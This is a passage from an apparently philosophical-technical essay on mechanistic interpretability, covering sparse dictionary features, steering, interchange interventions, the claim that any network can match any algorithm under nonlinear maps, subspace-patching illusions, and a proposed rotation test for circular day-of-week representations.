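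The two methods had almost identical effects. Across all layers and token positions, their correlation was 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B and above 0.9999 for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Patching has an effect at only some of these places, mainly the subject in early layers and the last token in later ones, so the high correlations partly reflect places where neither method has an effect. The average difference between the scores was 0.001 or less for two of the models and 0.0014 for the third.

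The experiment is better evidence than reconstruction because it shows that the part of the activation the code describes is enough to change what the later layers compute. The 29% of variation that the code misses in Qwen3-8B's sentence representations may not matter for naming the subject. But a sum of word–role features would predict the same difference between "linguist" and "actor" in subject position, since the part they share cancels out when the two are compared. The experiment therefore gives causal support for additivity but doesn't show whether the units are whole word–role pairs or their separate parts.

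### Could a list of features be complete?

The strong feature hypothesis, the most ambitious view of dictionary features, is that a network computes entirely with directions that each represent one understandable property. A large enough dictionary would then describe the whole computation. Paulo and Belrose connect this kind of view with the hope of checking that a model will never lie by going through its features. Good evidence supports the claim that many properties have their own directions, but this is far from enough to establish the strong hypothesis.

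It is hard to say what counts as one property. A network might have a direction for dogs, for greyhounds or for racing greyhounds, and a larger dictionary will usually include all three. If the network builds these from parts, the longer list is a worse description, just as a list of a hundred coloured shapes doesn't show that they are combinations of ten colours and ten shapes.

Some directions may also have a role in a computation without representing anything in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step needs a counter, but a researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate the counter might see no pattern. Other directions could be used differently by different later parts of the network, so no single label would be right. Researchers can easily overlook both possibilities when they interpret features one at a time by reading the text that activates them.

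Finally, a network may have knowledge that none of its activations represent. A chess program can choose a move by searching thousands of continuations without having any state that represents why the move is good. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. The network that maps Monday to Wednesday with a single matrix also has tacit knowledge. It follows the rule "two days later", but the rule is in its weights, and no feature of its activations would reveal it.

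### The case for directions

Klindt and colleagues give the best theoretical defence. If a network's activations are a linear function of the underlying properties, and only a few of many possible properties are present at a time, then results from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) give the conditions under which the activations have only one sparse description. Under those conditions, sparse coding can recover the true properties, apart from their order, even when there are more properties than dimensions. On this account, the directions are facts about the network, and the dictionary is an attempt to find them.

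A defender can also explain why dictionaries differ between runs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the objective having many local optima, so the true directions may exist even if each run finds only some of them. The natural candidates for these directions are the stable features found by Gerasimov and colleagues, which carry most of the information that matters for prediction. People also tend to find sparse directions easier to understand. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study of word vectors in which people's judgements on an interpretability test had a precision of 92% for sparse, non-negative dimensions and 46% for the dimensions of an ordinary matrix factorisation.

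The guarantee holds only under conditions that circles violate. Bhalla and colleagues prove one version for an idealised decoder. It requires the cosine between any two directions to be below $1/(2k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of directions needed to span the curve's space. For a circle in a plane, $k$ is 2 and the limit is 1/3. A dictionary with one direction for each day of the week exceeds that limit, because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.623. The defence therefore works best for properties that are simply present or absent, as many probably are.

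Steering, the other main source of support, has produced mixed results. Kantamneni and colleagues mention two studies with positive results. In one, autoencoder features helped remove bias from a classifier. In the other, switching features off worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions. In a third study, fixing the values of related features was less effective than simpler methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons.

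Successful steering shows that later layers respond to movement along a direction, but not that the direction is a unit. In the sum code, adding $(1,-1,0,0)$ turns a blue square into a red square. This replaces blue with red if the dictionary contains parts, or one whole object with another if it contains combinations. The activations are the same either way, so the network's behaviour isn't evidence for one description over the other. If the same shift also turns a blue triangle red, that is evidence of a reusable colour component, whichever dictionary was used to choose the shift.

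Steering can do more to reveal a curve. Bhalla and colleagues saw the same smooth changes along curves as Wurgaft and colleagues, and they argue that steering with a single feature is often unreliable because it moves the activation off the curve. Suppose a researcher adds the "Monday" feature at full strength to an activation for Thursday. In the one-hot code, the result has both days fully present. In the circle code, the result lies less than halfway from the centre to the circle, in the direction midway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

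## Whether interventions on activations can settle the format

Steering shows that changing an activation affects later layers, but almost any large enough change will alter the output somehow. A stricter intervention starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows. The researcher changes one internal value and checks whether the output becomes exactly what the hypothesis predicts.

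### Swapping one value in an addition network

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x+y$, stores the result at a particular location, and then adds $z$. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on $(1,2,3)$. The output is 6.
2. Run it on $(4,5,6)$ and record the activation at the chosen location. If the hypothesis is right, this activation stands for 9.
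3. Run the network on $(1,2,3)$ again, but overwrite the activation at that location with the recorded one and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm, by setting $x+y$ to 9 while $z$ stays at 3. The algorithm gives 12.
5. Check whether the network's output is also 12.

Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. An output of 6 would mean that the location has no effect, as in their other addition network, where a hidden value is always $i+j$ but the output doesn't depend on it. An output of 15 would suggest that the location also carries $z$.

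With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million pairs to test. If the network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them, and on the matching swaps for $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable. Real networks rarely match every time, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

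Even a perfect score is weak evidence about format. The sum $x+y$ has 19 possible values. One network might store it as a position on a number line and add $z$, while another might store it in a one-hot code and look up the answer in a table with 190 entries. Every swap replaces one of the 19 sums with another, so both networks pass all the tests.

### Searching for a rotated subspace

Networks often spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons with the values

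$$a=(x+y)+2z,\qquad b=2(x+y)-z,$$

and the output is $(3a+b)/5$, which equals $x+y+z$. The neurons are at $(9,3)$ for the input $(1,2,3)$ and at $(21,12)$ for $(4,5,6)$. Swapping only $a$ gives an output of 13.2, and swapping only $b$ gives 7.8. But the direction $(1,2)$ carries $x+y$ alone, and the perpendicular direction $(2,-1)$ carries $z$ alone. Swapping only the part of the activation along $(1,2)$ moves it to $(15,15)$, and the output is then 12, as the algorithm predicts.

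To do this in general, an analyst chooses an invertible alignment map, applies it to both activations, swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and reverses the map. If the map is a rotation, the new activation is

$$h' = h + P(h_{\text{source}}-h),$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace assigned to the variable. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation. The analyst decides how many dimensions the variable gets, and training adjusts the rotation until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The network's own weights don't change.

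A rotation preserves distances, so it can't turn a one-hot code into a circle. But a high score doesn't show how the values are arranged inside the subspace, because each swap carries over whatever is there. The size of the subspace does provide a clue. If swapping a two-dimensional subspace is enough to change the day, later layers depend only on seven positions in a plane. These can't be a one-hot code, because its seven points would be equidistant, and seven equidistant points don't fit in a plane. But the days could be in any order there, and later layers might use the positions only to distinguish the days.

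### What it takes to implement a computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the same ideas to answer the older philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation. They allow us to redescribe the system with new variables, as long as the redescription is invertible, and then to group those variables and ignore distinctions within each group. A system implements an algorithm only if these steps produce the algorithm, with matching results under interventions as well as in ordinary runs.

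The main example is a task from research on children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. A neural network trained on the task implements this algorithm, but the correspondence appears only after rotating the network's activations.

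Suppose a circuit computes whether the first pair matches, and computes the final answer directly from all four objects, with no component for the second pair. We can still define a variable that is true when the first pair's result equals the final answer. This variable is true exactly when the second pair matches, so under this description the circuit also implements the natural algorithm. But changing the first pair's result now means replacing the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer, not just overwriting a value.

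Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even strange redescriptions as implementations, because these redescriptions show how to control the system in the algorithm's terms. They suggest that a part of a network gets its content from the role of the variable it matches, and they adopt Harding's criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation.

On their account, the encoding matters for predicting what a system will do with new inputs. A child who uses a general judgement of sameness should be able to handle pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. If the redescription does not reflect how the system works, we have no reason to expect this. They therefore think generalisation may justify limiting redescription, for example to linear maps, and that the right limits may differ between brains and artificial networks. In a 2025 study they cite, Huang and colleagues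 used variables found with linear maps to help predict a language model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Without such a limit, causal abstraction faces the same objection as the encoding view, that some matching structure always exists. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

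- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

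Most of these conditions are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly any token in practice.

The proof uses the fact that each activation identifies its input. A single real number can encode a whole activation, so a complicated enough map can put all the information about the activation, and therefore about the input, into every new coordinate. The coordinate assigned to $x+y$ then determines the whole input, not just $x+y$. Swapping that coordinate creates a combination that no ordinary run produces, and the inverse map can send this combination to any unused activation. In the proof, the map is built to send it to one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In the addition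 example, the map would send the mixture of $(1,2,3)$ and $(4,5,6)$ to an activation that leads to 12. The answer would be correct because of how the analyst built the map, not because the network adds anything.

### Experiments on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks, comparing rotations with flexible nonlinear maps. They began with a three-layer network that compares two pairs. With rotations, the match to the natural algorithm was much worse in the third layer, which seems to show where the network encodes its judgements. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

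No map worked for one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy stayed at about 50% on this yes-or-no task. The nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy but not the full set of 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to learn the map that the theorem describes.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompts introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ended with a phrase like "Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training.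 Rotations were nearly perfect only on the fully trained model.

These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. They also depend on how the maps were tested, because the new test sentences reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map remained perfect and the rotation still did reasonably well. As with probes, leaving values out of training can show whether a map has memorised its answers.

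### Why causal evidence needs a limit on encoding

A high score shows that the network behaves like the algorithm under some permitted map. If the analyst permits every invertible map, we should expect a suitable map to exist whatever the network's format, so its existence is not evidence for any particular format. Causal evidence therefore supports a claim about format only if we also assume some limit on how the network encodes information. This is a problem for the use view, because researchers need that assumption before interventions can show how later layers use the encoding.

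If an intervention method can only rotate the activations, its success is evidence that a linear subspace plays the variable's role. Failure is ambiguous, because the network might lack the variable or encode it nonlinearly. In the Pythia models, the accuracy of rotations roughly followed the models' own ability. Sutter and colleagues were tempted to conclude from this that the models encode the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify that formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a rotation can partly learn the task.

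The architecture gives an independent reason for the limit in some places, such as a residual stream where RMS normalisation fixes the ratios of distances. But this doesn't guarantee that every variable has its own linear subspace. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues in which small recurrent networks learned to repeat sequences. The networks represented each symbol by the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence by the vector's length. The vectors for the same symbol in two positions therefore lay along one line, and no rotation could give symbol and position separate subspaces. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

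### The dispute over subspace patching

Rotations can also produce misleading successes. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping a subspace can change a model's behaviour through a parallel pathway instead of through the feature under study. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes such a pathway as dormant.

A made-up addition network with three hidden neurons shows how this can happen. The first neuron holds $x+y$, but the output does not depend on it. The second is 0 for every input, although the output would add twice its value if it were nonzero. The third holds $x+y+z$, which the output copies. The analyst swaps the part of the activation along $(1,1,0)$.

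| Run | Ignored neuron | Silent neuron | Working neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,2,3)$ | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| $(4,5,6)$ | 9 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| $(1,2,3)$ after the swap | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The ignored neuron differs by 6 between the two inputs. The swap adds half of that difference to the ignored neuron and half to the silent one, and the silent neuron then raises the output by 6. This is exactly the change the algorithm predicts, and the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, even though the network never uses the stored value of $x+y$ in ordinary runs.

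According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that they depend on the definition of causality. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) The reply is partly persuasive for the example, since moving the activation along $(1,1,0)$ does control the output. But that doesn't show how the network normally adds. A claim about the format that a network's computations use concerns the pathways that carry differences between ordinary inputs, and the silent neuron carries none.

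### Activations that the network never produces

The activation after the swap, $(6,3,6)$, doesn't correspond to any input, because the silent neuron is always 0 in an ordinary run. In the earlier two-neuron network, the swap produced $(15,15)$, which is the activation for the input $(4,5,3)$. The proof by Sutter and colleagues also relies on activations that never occur in an ordinary run.

After a swap, a researcher can check whether the altered activation matches the one the network produces for an ordinary input with the intended values. If it does, the swap has put that layer into a state the network can reach without intervention. An exact match is unlikely in a language model, because activations carry a lot of other information. The researcher can instead check whether the altered activation is about as close to ordinary activations with those values as those activations are to one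 another.

Swapping in a value from a real run can still produce an activation that never occurs in one. In the misleading example, the value along $(1,1,0)$ and the rest of the activation each came from a real run, but the two never occur together. Swapping a whole activation guarantees a state that does occur at that location, although it may still conflict with what the model computes at other token positions.

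An activation unlike those the network normally produces can still show what later layers would do with it, which matters if format is a disposition. It is weaker evidence about what the network ordinarily does. Feucht and colleagues could steer calendar answers only when they made the circles ten times their usual size, so the same caution applies to their result.

### Whether the value matters or its format

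Even if every swap produces a familiar activation, the result may show only that the value matters. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer a way to match claims to evidence. They use the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three levels:

- **Association.** The activation correlates with the day.
- **Intervention.** Changing the activation changes the model's answers on average over a set of prompts.
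- **Counterfactual.** For this particular prompt, a different activation would have led to a different answer.

Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and they describe the review as a pilot. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers and argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims.

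For questions about format, Joshi and colleagues' more useful recommendation is to state which hypotheses the evidence can't distinguish. Which hypotheses those are depends on what the researcher does to the system. In their example, only one of two iron filings is magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them reveals no difference, but bringing a magnet near them does.

Replacing the activation for "Monday" with the one for "Friday" shows that the value matters, but the result would be the same whether the model used a rotation or a lookup. Showing that the format matters requires an intervention whose result would differ between the two.

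### A fixed-angle test for the days of the week

Suppose a model answers prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and its average activations for the seven days lie on a circle in some plane. A researcher could rotate the part of the activation in that plane by a fixed angle, leave the rest unchanged, and measure the change in the model's scores for each answer. If later layers process the circle uniformly, the rotation should have the same effect from every starting day.

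A good first angle is 51.4°, one seventh of a full turn, which moves Monday's position to Tuesday's. If every answer moves forward by one day, the model depends on this plane and the days are in calendar order. If the days were in a random order, the shift would usually differ from one starting day to another. If the model identified days by information outside the plane, the rotation would have little or no effect. If consecutive days were two places apart on the circle, every answer would shift by four days, so the shifts can be equal even when distances on the circle don't match the calendar.

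A lookup also passes this version of the test, because the rotated activation lands where the next day normally is. Rotating by a smaller angle can distinguish the two mechanisms. The table shows how much higher "Wednesday" scores than "Thursday" when the day in the prompt is "Monday". I assume that the model scores each answer by its dot product with a point on a circle of radius 1, and that the lookup uses the nearest day.

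| Angle added | Lead of "Wednesday" with a rotation | Lead of "Wednesday" with a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| 17.1° | 0.129 | 0.377 |
| 34.3° | −0.129 | −0.377 |
| 51.4° | −0.377 | −0.377 |

The model's top answer is the same in both columns at every angle, so the researcher has to look at the scores, or preferably at a later activation. The pattern should also hold for all seven days, since a gradual change between one pair of days could be a coincidence.

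The two hypotheses make different predictions for points between the days, which the network may rarely produce. Small rotations reduce this problem. A rotation of 6° is within the range of the shifts that Gupta and colleagues saw when a prompt mentioned a clock time. It would still reduce the rotating network's lead by 22%, from 0.377 to 0.293, while leaving the lookup's lead unchanged. Rotating the activation by an equal distance in other planes would show how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the activation.

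Real circles are also uneven, so a turn of 51.4° sometimes falls short of the next day and sometimes overshoots it. A later activation should preserve these errors if later layers rotate the circle, but should match one of the seven days if they use a lookup. Gupta and colleagues ran a steering experiment close to this test and found a stepwise response, which favours a lookup.

Some lookups would respond gradually because they blend their entries according to how near the activation is to each day. These lookups use distances, so on the combined view they would count as using metric structure. On the encoding view, the circle has a metric format regardless of the test's result.

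The counterpart for compositional structure is to check that one shift or edit has the same effect across shapes, or across word–role pairs.
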